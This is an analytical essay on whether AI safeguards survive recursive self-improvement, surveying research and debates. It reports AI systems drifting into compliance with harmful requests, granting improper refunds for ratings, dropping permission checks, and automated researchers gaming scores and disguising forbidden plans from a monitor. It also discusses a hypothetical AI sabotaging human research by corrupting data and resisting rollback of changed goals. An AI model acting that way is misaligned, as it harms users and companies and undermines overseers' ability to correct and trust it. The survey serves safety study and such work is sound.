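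Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose a fixed budget for this kind of error. If αₙ is the permitted chance of wrongly accepting the nth change, the designer chooses the values so that

$$\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\dots\le\alpha.$$

The chance of *ever* accepting a change that brings no improvement is then at most α. For example, a designer could allow a 2.5 per cent chance of error for the first change and half as much for each later one, which keeps the total below 5 per cent however long the chain gets. This is close to the limit on total risk that Yudkowsky wanted for long chains of modifications. But the tenth change then has to pass a test with an error rate of about 0.005 per cent, so the system needs far more evidence and will reject more good changes.

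*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) adds that a better score on fresh data is not enough if the system can keep expanding the range of versions it could become. With enough versions and too little data, some will score well by chance.

Neither a proof nor a stricter test would have stopped the agent from deleting the markers, because deleting them did raise the score. A Gödel machine with that score as its utility function could have proved this and made the same change, since its proofs guarantee improvement only on the stated objective. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) therefore lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, and accepts a new evaluator only if it passes a check against known correct answers. This helps where such answers exist, but there are often none for honesty or good intentions.

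### Agents that learn from their own experience

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for safety problems in agents that improve themselves by retraining their model, storing memories, making tools or reorganising their workflow. They call unintended changes from this self-improvement "misevolution".

One of the largest declines came from memory alone, with no change to the model's weights. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench for three rounds and wrote notes summarising the strategies it had used. When it was then asked to write harmful code, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests without its notes and 54.4 per cent with them. Telling it to treat the notes only as reference material raised refusals to 66.9 per cent. The comparison doesn't show whether the advice in the notes caused the drop or whether any long set of coding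 notes would have had the same effect.

Retraining also eroded safety. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns from trying to solve them. Shao and colleagues measured safety every 10 steps over 200 steps of this training and found that it fell gradually, even though the problems contained no explicitly harmful material. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before the Absolute Zero training.

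A simulated customer-service agent changed much more suddenly. It behaved safely until about round 60 of 100, then began giving refunds it shouldn't have given. Shortly before, it had granted one unreasonable request and received a high rating, and it concluded that refunds bring good ratings. The logs support this explanation, but the timing is rough because the researchers used only ten test queries at each stage.

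The coding agent's notes and Absolute Zero look like accidental drift, because refusing harmful requests did not affect success at the task. The service agent's refunds resulted from a flawed measure, since the agent learned to please customers at the company's expense. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that researchers have to examine intermediate versions to identify cumulative harm. Testing only at the beginning and end would not have distinguished Absolute Zero's slow decline from the service agent's sudden one.

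An automatic optimiser spent 20 iterations improving how an agent organised its coding work. As a side effect, the share of harmful requests the agent refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The new workflow generated three answers and selected one. For a harmful request, the selection step could favour the most detailed answer, which was also the most dangerous.

The results on tools are weaker evidence that safety declined. Agents made or used tools unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average, but the researchers had no earlier, safer version of the agents to compare with, so the figure may just reflect how carelessly the models wrote code to begin with.

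### Models that teach the next version

Self-distillation, a training method in which the same model serves as teacher and student, comes closer to a chain of successors. The teacher sees a request with an extra cue, and the student learns to give the teacher's answer without seeing the cue. The updated student then becomes the teacher for the next round.

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) ran this loop on two open models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B. They trained on 20 harmful requests, all of which the models initially refused or answered safely. With the cue "Excellent", compliance with harmful requests on a separate benchmark rose from 31 to 97 per cent for Qwen3 and from 26 to 94 per cent for Phi-4. Performance on control tasks such as mathematics stayed intact. In a variant where the student generated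 the answers, compliance reached only 47 to 57 per cent.

The cue "I like Owls" also made the models less safe, but "Do not help with my request" did not. In a more realistic version, a simulated user gave friendly feedback and praised the model's refusals, but Qwen3's compliance still rose, to as much as 64 per cent.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the first few words of an answer and that each round amplifies the change. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the odds that a model opens with a compliant phrase such as "Sure" are 1 to 1,000, and the cue multiplies those odds by 1.1. If each student copies its teacher exactly, the odds after n rounds are

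$$\frac{1.1^n}{1000},$$

which makes a compliant opening as likely as not after about 73 rounds. A cue with no noticeable effect in any single round could therefore reverse the model's behaviour, provided that nothing in the loop corrects it.

Each round of the experiment was a single training step on one request and one answer, so it doesn't correspond to a complete new model. The researchers reported the stage of training with the greatest misalignment, after excluding models that had started to produce nonsense. Random harmless requests did not cause the effect, and the researchers found the harmless requests that did with the help of an already misaligned model. The figures therefore show how far drift can go under unfavourable conditions, not what ordinary training does. The effect did get stronger, however, as models grew from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

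Models can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. They told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers alone, and the student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student started from different pretrained networks. A company's successive models share a starting network if it keeps training the previous model, but may not if it trains the next one from scratch.

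Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning is fragile. It appeared when they trained a small set of additional weights (a technique called LoRA) and disappeared when they retrained the whole network. It also depended on the instructions that accompanied each request. In one case, a student model gave wolves as its answer 8.9 per cent of the time before training. After training, it did so 50.4 per cent of the time when tested with the same instructions used in training, but only 12.9 per cent of the time without any instructions.

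This makes it less likely that hidden traits routinely pass from one model to the next, but doesn't rule it out. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains them. Transmission may also be hard to recognise outside an experiment. Gong and colleagues point out that similar failures in several descendants might have a common cause, so they do not prove that one model passed the fault to another.

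### Safety checks at every step

Safety can also improve from one version to the next. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that begins each round by attacking the current model to find harmful requests it will answer. An automated research system then tries ways to train the model against these attacks. A new version replaces the old one only if it is safer, still follows instructions well and does not refuse too many harmless requests.

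The researchers then tested the models with X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack method not used in training. Its average success rate across four models fell from 86.01 to 31.45 per cent. Among the leading commercial and open models in their comparison, the lowest rate was 56.69 per cent. This is good evidence that developers can repair faults faster than new ones appear when repair is the aim. It is weaker evidence about self-improvement in general, because safety was the objective and the search procedure and tests stayed the same.

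Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied the harder case in which the objective is something other than safety. They had language models edit small programs over several generations, and in many runs the goal was to make the programs cheaper to operate. Each program had to check a user's permission before acting. Some programs saved money by reusing an earlier answer instead of checking again, and these programs passed all the tests.

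After four generations, the researchers introduced a new rule under which permission could lapse without the record the program consulted changing. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 now acted without permission. The original program, which checked every time, still worked. Programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had edited tended to refuse permitted requests, and those that Qwen3 Coder had edited remained correct. A modification that was safe when the system made it can therefore cause a safeguard to fail when conditions change.

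Whether unsafe programs stayed in use depended on how the system selected programs. In 48 further runs using selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, 22 unsafe programs stayed in use because the system relied on old test scores, even though every affected archive already contained a correct program. After the researchers updated the scores, the standard tests found no unsafe programs still in use, but tests with new combinations of events found 3 out of 48.

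They also found that a system can reject every bad successor and still be unsafe if the version it is already running has failed too. It must then return to an older version that passes the current tests, or pause until it has one. In the main study, programs under this rule ended up fully correct and still cost over 43 per cent less to run, not counting the cost of the tests.

Permission is unusually easy to check, because a record of the program's actions shows whether it broke the rules. Truthfulness is harder, as *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. The study put the model Qwen3-8B through up to 20 cycles of improvement on 189 tasks, with several automatic safeguards. Quality rose by 18.3 per cent in coding and 16.8 per cent in mathematics, with no violations of the safety constraints. On truthfulness questions, it rose by only 3.8 per cent and there were 170 violations,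 more than half of them fabrications.

Sahoo and colleagues also report that an index of "goal drift" stayed below its danger threshold on average. However, the loop stops when the index crosses the threshold, so the design partly guarantees this result. The index measures changes in the meaning, wording and structure of the model's output, which may be only weakly related to its goals. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5 per cent in one place and 91.5 per cent in another, so its figures need some caution.

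### What models choose when asked

The study closest to deliberate choice is *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), which let six language models edit their own system prompts, the standing instructions for how a model should behave. Each model began with an empty prompt. It could draft a new version, test it in conversations, and then either adopt the change or declare that it was finished. The theme of each run was freedom, happiness or improvement.

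Over 54 runs, all six models wrote similar values into their prompts, including honesty, clarity and curiosity. These values stayed stable even in runs with more than a hundred modifications. The two Claude models eventually decided to stop in every run.

This result is evidence for stability, but it is limited. The models' weights stayed the same, so whatever led a model to write "honesty" into its first prompt was still there when it wrote the hundredth. None of the three themes gave a model an obvious reason to give up honesty. A model's behaviour also may not match the values stated in its prompts.

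Researchers have also asked models about successors directly. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that some models trained to describe themselves in particular ways rejected modifications to themselves and approved of copying themselves more often than before. Even a self-description without any goals or preferences could have such effects. However, the models had no tools or access to their own weights, and the researchers did not test whether the stated preferences affected what the models did.

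*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question in which a model can choose to pass its own values to its successor while making the successor look properly aligned to evaluators. This is very close to the case that worries Demski, but the model only picks an answer and doesn't create a successor.

### A direct test of tiling

Researchers could build a direct test from the permission experiment, in which an outside rule decided which program would run next. The agent would instead choose its own successor from two candidates, one that checks permission every time and one that never checks and costs less to run. It would know the difference and face no penalty for either choice. If its safeguard belongs to a set of properties that tiles, it should not prefer the cheaper candidate.

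The researchers would need two comparisons to identify why the agent lost the check. In the first, the agent would choose between the same candidates without being able to tell which has the check, so any loss would be accidental. In the second, the agent's score would reflect the full harm of every unauthorised action. If the agent still dropped the check, a flawed score would be an unlikely explanation.

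The experiment would also have to run the successor and let it choose a successor of its own. If agents kept the check in 95 per cent of choices and never restored it once lost, only about 60 per cent of chains would still have it after ten generations. An experiment with a single choice could easily miss this problem. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists as an open question how safety requirements persist over longer sequences of updates when the mechanism that makes the improvements also changes.

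A test of the Vingean principle would need at least some candidates that are more capable than the agent choosing them, so that the agent has to judge them from their design and test results. The agent would also need to understand what the safeguard is for. Otherwise it might keep the safeguard only because familiar code looks safer.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the agent's choice should reveal its preferences. An agent may keep the check only because it suspects a test, so the researchers would have to vary how strongly it suspects that it is being watched.

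## Could the problem be left to the AI systems themselves?

People could leave the problem of stable self-improvement to AI systems if the first system to work on it shared human values and accurately judged the risks of its own designs. Christiano assumes both conditions and concludes that self-modification then needs no special solution. His critics mostly accept the reasoning but doubt that anyone could know whether a real system meets the conditions.

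### The case for delegation

In his essay on Arbital, Christiano argues that an agent deciding whether to create a successor is just making another estimate. If the agent has the same values as people and estimates any empirical or mathematical quantity as well as they do, it won't predictably rate a successor too high or too low, so it will give the successor the right weight in its decision. He concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to building such an agent, and that if they don't, they can leave it to the agent.

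Christiano dismisses the worry that A would be careless about its successors, because an agent with human values and well-calibrated beliefs will balance reliability against efficiency the way people would want.

A more plausible worry is that A would fall behind by being careful, correctly refusing every risky change while competitors move faster and let their systems' values drift. Theoretical work done now could then save the careful developers time. Christiano replies that an AI system with human-level reasoning would also be human-level at assessing and engineering reliable systems, so it could do this work when the need arises. He suspects a head start on it isn't worth much, and he thinks the main disagreement is about whether building a reliable successor is an exceptionally hard problem.

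### A 1 per cent risk and a 10 per cent risk

Suppose a successor is worth 10 to everyone concerned if it turns out well and −500 if it turns out badly. If p is the chance that it turns out badly, its expected value is

$$10(1-p)-500p=10-510p.$$

At a risk of 1 per cent, the expected value of building the successor is 4.9, so it looks worth building. At 10 per cent, the expected value is −41. The break-even risk is about 2 per cent. An agent that mistakes a 10 per cent risk for a 1 per cent risk will build the successor, even if it shares human values completely and does the arithmetic correctly.

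Estimates that are right on average don't prevent this. Suppose the agent considers many designs, each with a true risk of 10 per cent, and rates half of them at 1 per cent and the other half at 19 per cent. Its estimates average 10 per cent, but it builds only the designs it rates at 1 per cent, and each of those has an expected value of −41. The agent needs calibration, which means that about one in a hundred of the designs it rates at 1 per cent turn out badly.

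Christiano assumes the agent is calibrated, but he uses human judgement as the standard, and people have no track record of deciding correctly whether to create minds more capable than their own. An agent could match human judgement and still be badly calibrated on this question.

The assumption about values matters just as much. An agent that counts the bad outcome as only −50 will build the successor at a 10 per cent risk, because by its own standard the expected value is

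$$0.9\times 10-0.1\times 50=4.$$

Better estimates wouldn't change its decision.

### Learning which reasoning to trust

An agent's calibration depends on which patterns of reasoning it accepts. Christiano doubts that every later system would repeat the mistake if designers left out a valid pattern. If the pattern matters for prediction, he expects the agent to accept it, at least as suggestive evidence, and he thinks this is as true of the laws of arithmetic as of the laws of nature. He points out that people have debated the rules of logic and developed them to fit the facts. And if people are born with some grasp of logic, it came from evolution, a process that involves no reasoning.

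Christiano thinks people also learn to trust themselves from experience, so he concludes that an agent should treat its own judgement like the view of a wise peer, which may be strong evidence but which new considerations can overturn. If the agent learns that it gives a statement a probability of 49 per cent and that the statement is true, it starts to believe the statement. He thinks it can handle self-referential sentences in a similar way, so Gödelian difficulties don't seem especially troubling to him. On this view, a formal technique that lets an agent build successors is promising only if it corresponds to better predictions.

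He grants that nobody knows how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, or how the output of a reasoning process can count as evidence. But he suspects researchers will have to answer these questions to build a human-level reasoner.

A track record is harder to get for successors than for everyday predictions. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below the 2 per cent break-even point in the example, an agent would need about 150 comparable successors in a row without a failure. Christiano expects only tens of major changes before early work becomes obsolete. Most of the record would therefore have to come from smaller or easier cases, and the agent would have to judge how closely they resemble the new one. The agent would also count any successor that hid its faults as a success.

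### Fallenstein's two doubts

Fallenstein's *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* (2014) was the fullest reply to Christiano's essay, and it conceded a lot. Fallenstein now thought the best plan might be to build an agent with human-level ability in mathematical philosophy and let it improve itself tens of times. The resulting agent, perhaps 10 or 100 times as capable, would then design a way of making decisions reliable enough for an intelligence explosion. Earlier versions would keep running and check their successors' reasoning for mistakes and plans to deceive them.

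Fallenstein added the condition that the agent have a clean design that its makers understand. Otherwise they couldn't be confident that the checks covered everything that mattered. Given such an agent, Fallenstein thought the plan had a good chance of working, but doubted that people could be justifiably confident that

- the agent really pursues the goals its designers gave it, and
- its reasoning stays sound on surprising problems that nobody has tested it on.

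According to Fallenstein, Yudkowsky worried mainly about the agent's goals and initially thought a demanding test could settle the question about reasoning. If an agent proved fifty interesting theorems, and top mathematicians judged the proofs correct and insightful after a month of review, he expected an intelligence explosion starting from that agent to preserve its goals, whatever they were.

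Fallenstein objected that proving theorems doesn't exercise every kind of reasoning the agent would need. The agent might face an "ontological crisis", in which its picture of the world changes so much that the terms of its goal no longer clearly refer to anything. It might also have to start reasoning about itself as part of the world rather than separate from it. Fallenstein had the impression that these examples changed Yudkowsky's mind significantly. Christiano replied that both abilities are part of making good predictions about the world. He accepted that a system might predict well in some contexts and badly in others, but didn't think this especially likely.

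An engineered mind might lack the robustness that lets people reason about strange new problems. People can do this although evolution did not select them for philosophy, which might suggest that any generally intelligent system could do the same. Fallenstein answered that natural selection is far better than human engineers at making robust things, such as trees that survive holes in their trunks. The robustness of human reasoning may therefore be a result of that selection.

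One test Fallenstein proposed is directly relevant to the worry about locked-in standards. Researchers would put bad patterns of reasoning into an agent's memory and see whether it rejects them. The agent should also be able to withdraw conclusions it has already drawn from a method that turns out to be bad. For Christiano's reply to hold, the agent must also be able to pick up a good pattern that its designers left out, which researchers could test by withholding one.

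Christiano agreed that getting the goals right was the main difficulty, but was less convinced that research on stable self-modification would help. His doubt seems right for tiling in its narrow sense, because if the first system has the wrong goals, delegating the problem to it fails however well it preserves them.

### Able to build before able to judge

An AI system may learn to build better AI systems before it can judge whether they are safe. Issawiki's *Competence gap* defines the gap as the difference between a system's ability to design better AI systems and its ability to design better *aligned* ones. It traces the term to Daniel Dewey, who credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If the gap is large, the agent in Christiano's argument arrives too late, because systems that are better at building AI than at aligning it will already have built several generations of successors.

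AI systems seem to gain abilities unevenly, since they now write most of Anthropic's new code but are weaker at choosing what to try next. A system that can work out which designs are effective might still be expected to understand why it is effective itself, but this inference is more plausible for abilities than for motivation. The system could know exactly why a network writes good code without knowing why the network follows instructions.

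In the comments on Fallenstein's post, Christiano said he wouldn't be surprised if AI automated the great majority of AI research tasks long before it reached broadly human level. Fallenstein thought that developers could probably handle this period with a small layer that only people can modify. The example was Milawa, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A user can replace its checker with one that accepts a more powerful proof language, as long as the old checker accepts a proof that the new one passes only theorems the old one could also have passed. Milawa avoids the Löbian obstacle because the part that makes the replacement is fixed, so the proof doesn't have to cover it.

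Fallenstein thought such a layer was unsuitable for an AI system that acts in the world because it ties the system to a single architecture. In AI labs today, human control over training and release plays a similar role.

### Would an AI system refuse to build a successor?

If a system can tell that it doesn't know how to align its successor, it may decide not to build one. Salib argues on this basis that AI systems would fear self-improvement. He imagines a paper clip maker, AI1, considering whether to build a more capable AI2.

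Giving AI2 a copy of AI1's training objective might not work. If the objective rewards AI1 only for paper clips that AI1 makes, the copy will reward AI2 only for those that AI2 makes, and AI1 will have built itself a stronger rival. AI1 could instead give both systems one shared objective. But training often produces goals that only correlated with the objective during training. Salib gives the example of an AI system that researchers rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed one key. Chests always outnumbered keys in training, so the system learned to collect every key it could find. When the researchers put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys.

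AI1 may similarly have learned to value *bending* metal into paper clips. AI2 might discover that casting them is more efficient and come to value casting. AI2 would then be an improvement by the original objective but a disaster by AI1's own standards. AI1 can't simply copy its real goals into AI2, because they are spread over billions of numbers that it may be no better at interpreting than people are. The agents in Everitt and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, have an explicit utility function to pass on.

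Salib thinks what happens next depends on the order in which an AI system acquires three abilities: *improving* itself, *recognising* the risk that a successor would have different goals, and *aligning* a successor with itself.

| Order of arrival | What the system does | Danger to people at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising, improving, aligning | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
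| Recognising, aligning, improving | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Improving, recognising, aligning | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improving, aligning, recognising | Improves without stopping | High |
| Aligning first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

He thinks the order in the first row is by far the most likely. To recognise the risk, an AI needs only some awareness of its own goals and of how a successor's might differ, whereas to improve AI it also needs advanced research skills. Aligning a capable system is harder still, since most ways of building one leave it misaligned. If alignment were easy enough for AIs to master first, people would probably soon manage it too.

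Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if AI systems can influence it. He thinks they might resist competitive pressure better than people do, for instance by showing one another their code. They might even sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs, to keep people from building more capable systems.

### How much protection would that fear give?

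The pause that Salib predicts ends when the system can align a successor *with itself*. Such a successor helps people only if the system's goals already suit them. Otherwise it will be more capable and just as misaligned. Salib accepts that people would have to solve alignment before the AI system does. A system that took part in their research would then have a reason to use what it learned for itself and withhold it from them. A system that sabotaged work on its replacement would also be failing to be corrigible, even if the sabotage delayed something worse.

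Several readers of Salib's shorter forum version pointed out that a system can improve a great deal without creating a successor. It could run on faster processors, add a search engine, train narrow systems to use as tools, or make copies of itself and delete them after each task. One commenter expected such steps to take an AI system well above human level with little risk to its goals.

Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk. But he said his argument concerns the ones that might change a system's goals in unplanned ways, and that the safer ones are less likely to transform its abilities. This concession weakens his prediction, because many modest upgrades could add up, and a system with more resources would be better able to learn how to align a successor with itself. Another commenter suggested that the system could change itself in small steps and restore a backup if its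 values shifted. Salib replied, more convincingly, that a system whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones, so it wouldn't restore the old version.

The argument also barely applies to AI systems that don't control their own development. Salib's paper is dated May 2024, and its evidence comes from the time of GPT-4, which could explain the risk of misaligned successors but was not yet very good at AI research. He called it a serious danger that people might improve AI using narrow systems that are unaware of their own goals, but he set this case aside because such a system would not be improving *itself*. Since people still decide what to train, the rapid progress of 2026 neither confirms nor refutes his prediction of a plateau.

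### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

AI systems disposed to help could still be very useful, and in April 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith singled out automating alignment research as an especially important use of AI labour. Anthropic then asked, in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), whether models that contribute to their successors could also help align them. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported the largest test so far in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

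They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and set them to work on ten failures, one at a time. The failures included deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each would propose a training method, write it up, and use it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks.

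The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}.$$

A model that went from 60 to 80 per cent, for example, had closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The researchers combined these shares using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and banned the use of benchmark data and of answers from a stronger model.

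The automated researchers made progress on all ten failures, and for each one their top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The variety of benchmarks mattered, because methods tuned on only one did not generalise.

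For comparison, 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. They averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the automated search took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 per cent. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

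The comparison favoured the automated researchers, which could try a method, look at the score and try again, while the human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results. The automated figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it somewhat, whereas people supplied only about four ideas per failure. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should choose the benchmarks, AI systems should find promising methods, and people should then refine those methods.

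Another experiment came closer to a system aligning its own successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. However, Sonnet had been trying to raise the score on this audit, so the 65 per cent may overstate how well the model would do on other tests.

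### From fixing a failure to certifying a successor

In all these experiments, people had already decided what counted as a failure and how to measure it. The study's original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, was broader than the later one, which covers only "well-characterized" failures. To certify a successor, a system would also have to consider failures that nobody has described and judge whether good scores mean that the successor is safe. Chen and colleagues point out that without a benchmark, their automated researchers have nothing to improve.

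The automated researchers also sometimes cheated. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others it imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Monitoring found no cheating in the winning methods. But the reviewer was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 and might share the agents' blind spots, so the true rate could be higher. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

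Honest agents could also certify an unsafe successor, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps estimate the probability that the next is not *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that the estimate could be confident and badly wrong even if no agent sabotages the work.

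One reason is that the agents have to combine pieces of evidence that may all depend on the same assumption. Suppose a successor is as likely as not to be a schemer. It takes ten tests, which a sound system always passes and a schemer passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a schemer passes all ten with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so ten passes reduce the chance that the successor is a schemer to about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that schemers can recognise all ten tests and pass them at will. The chance that the successor is a schemer is then

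$$\frac{0.1+0.9/1024}{1+0.1+0.9/1024}\approx 9\%.$$

With the earlier payoffs of 10 and −500, an agent that overlooks this possibility will value the successor at about 9.5, even if it runs every test correctly. The successor's true expected value is about −37.

People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested.

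In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a wrong conclusion. In this field, that experiment may be the release of a dangerous system. This is a problem for Christiano's view that agents learn from experience how far to trust themselves, since an agent may get no safe chance to learn from its worst misjudgement. It is a weaker argument for leaving the work to people, because they would have no safe chance to learn either.

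Bowkis and colleagues rely on argument and do not measure how often such assessments go wrong, but they suggest ways to begin. Researchers could give an agent the working notes from a finished project too recent to be in its training data, and see whether it reaches the right conclusions. They could also test how well it predicts events that depend on one another. These tests would measure some of the judgement that Christiano takes for granted in his argument, though only on questions whose answers people can find out.

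## Which problems are said to come first, and what would more theory add now?

Researchers who rank other work above stable self-improvement want to get good values into the first system, keep AI systems open to correction, understand how trained models work internally, or slow development down. In 2026, all of these look more urgent than tiling theorems, although some depend on safeguards that persist from one system to the next. There is still a case for a small amount of theoretical work, but how strong that case is depends on how much time is left.

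### Values before their preservation

A system that faithfully preserves the wrong goal does harm, so it seems natural to get the goal right first. MIRI never claimed otherwise. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* prioritized reliable agent design because that area had the most questions researchers could already work on. The aim was an agent that designers could align with *some* goal, whatever it turned out to be.

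This order makes sense if designers can build the reasoning first and insert the goal afterwards. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, described a different approach in 2017, drawing heavily on Christiano's writing. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval, so it would learn values and reasoning together. A very harmful decision would then have to result from a series of steps that people had endorsed.

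Such a system wouldn't need a perfect model of what people want. Christiano compares the correct interpretation of human preferences to a point inside a huge crater of good-enough interpretations. A system that lands anywhere in the crater will ask its users what they want without manipulating them, and their answers will gradually bring it closer to the centre.

The crater argument assumes that the system keeps asking and listening as it becomes more capable. If each successor asks a little less than the system that built it, the line may eventually leave the crater. Christiano's approach makes the handover easier, because a successor only has to inherit a willingness to accept correction, but the handover still has to work. Dewey acknowledged that hardly anyone had studied whether learned reasoning stays reliable in systems far more powerful than people.

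Language models learn from human writing and human feedback, so they resemble the systems Dewey had in mind more than the agents in MIRI's theorems. He expected his approach to suit early advanced AI, and that part of his forecast has held up well.

### Keeping the ability to correct mistakes

The case for working on corrigibility and human oversight first is that if people can repair an AI system whenever it goes wrong, no single handover has to be extremely reliable. Dewey noted that academic researchers were already publishing on corrigibility, but few of them advocated MIRI's work on agent design.

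In his funding request, Demski replies that corrigibility is hard to combine with rational decision-making, as Stuart Armstrong and others have shown. An agent can usually achieve more of its goal if nobody switches it off or changes it. A corrigible system would also have to build corrigible successors, so corrigibility has to tile. That reply is hard to counter for a system that designs its own replacement, but it is weaker while people train every new model, because they can try to train corrigibility into each one.

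People could also stay in control by continuing to do part of the research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 437* that researchers at Meta have proposed "co-improving" AI, in which people and machines work together to build smarter systems. The researchers call self-improving AI "fraught with danger for humankind". Clark finds co-improvement a sensible goal but possibly hard to achieve. The trend at Anthropic suggests it would be hard because a company works more slowly if it insists on sharing tasks that an AI system can lead.

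### Looking inside trained models

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained neural network is computing. Their work applies to systems already in use. It might also catch faults that behavioural tests miss, because even a hidden objective must depend on something inside the network.

Tiling theory arguably needs this work too. Its theorems assume facts about an agent's goal and how it makes decisions. Researchers can't tell whether a neural network satisfies those assumptions until they can identify the relevant facts from its internals.

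Theorists answer that researchers also have to know what to look for. The 2025 update of *The Plan*, a research agenda on how minds form abstractions, claims that engineering usually works well where people have a solid theory, and that trial and error alone tends to fail because there are too many possibilities to search without one.

Demski's plans have moved in this direction. In his *project update*, he puts most of his hope in "condensation", a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat. Demski thinks it might lead to definitions of agency, alignment and corrigibility that still apply after a system's picture of the world changes. With such definitions, interpretability researchers could search a network for something more precise than "its goal". This is a good argument for theory but a weak one for further tiling theorems, since a theory of concepts might be useful without explaining when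 an agent trusts its successor.

### A learning algorithm that stays fixed

The commenter who suggested to Demski that researchers study systems with a fixed training procedure still thought tiling was important for a system that would rewrite itself all the way to superintelligence. But the commenter hoped it would be enough to have guarantees for a system that becomes very powerful without changing its learning algorithm.

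Demski asked how anyone could become confident that the system was not improving itself, since unknown inner agents might not respect the designers' limit. Demski also thought that knowing where training would eventually lead was not enough, because interesting learning systems take too long to get there.

The commenter answered that a good guarantee would cover this danger by showing that any misaligned part of the system was too contained to start improving itself, but doubted that people could work out how to set up such training within two decades.

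A system with a fixed learning algorithm can still change a lot, even without inner agents. For example, the coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested became much less safe when it used its own notes, though its weights stayed the same. Researchers who follow the commenter's suggestion would therefore also have to hold memory, tools and surrounding code fixed, or prove that changes to them can do little damage.

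### Buying time

Slowing development would not solve these problems, but it would leave more time to work on them and reduce the pressure to take risks. *Self-improvement races*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, observes that modifications that probably work are easier to find than modifications that are guaranteed to work. AI systems that accept some risk can therefore improve faster. If several systems compete, each has a reason to risk its own goals, and the likely result is one that none of them wanted.

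The essay suggests that this race could be worse than an arms race between countries. Two countries may each prefer the other's victory to an uncontrolled AI. An AI system with human values that faces a rival with very strange values has less reason to avoid risky self-modification, because defeat would be about as bad as corrupting its own goal. But AI systems may be better than countries at negotiating. This matters for tiling because a reliable but slow method of self-modification could lose the race to faster, unreliable ones, so success in theory might be useless without coordination.

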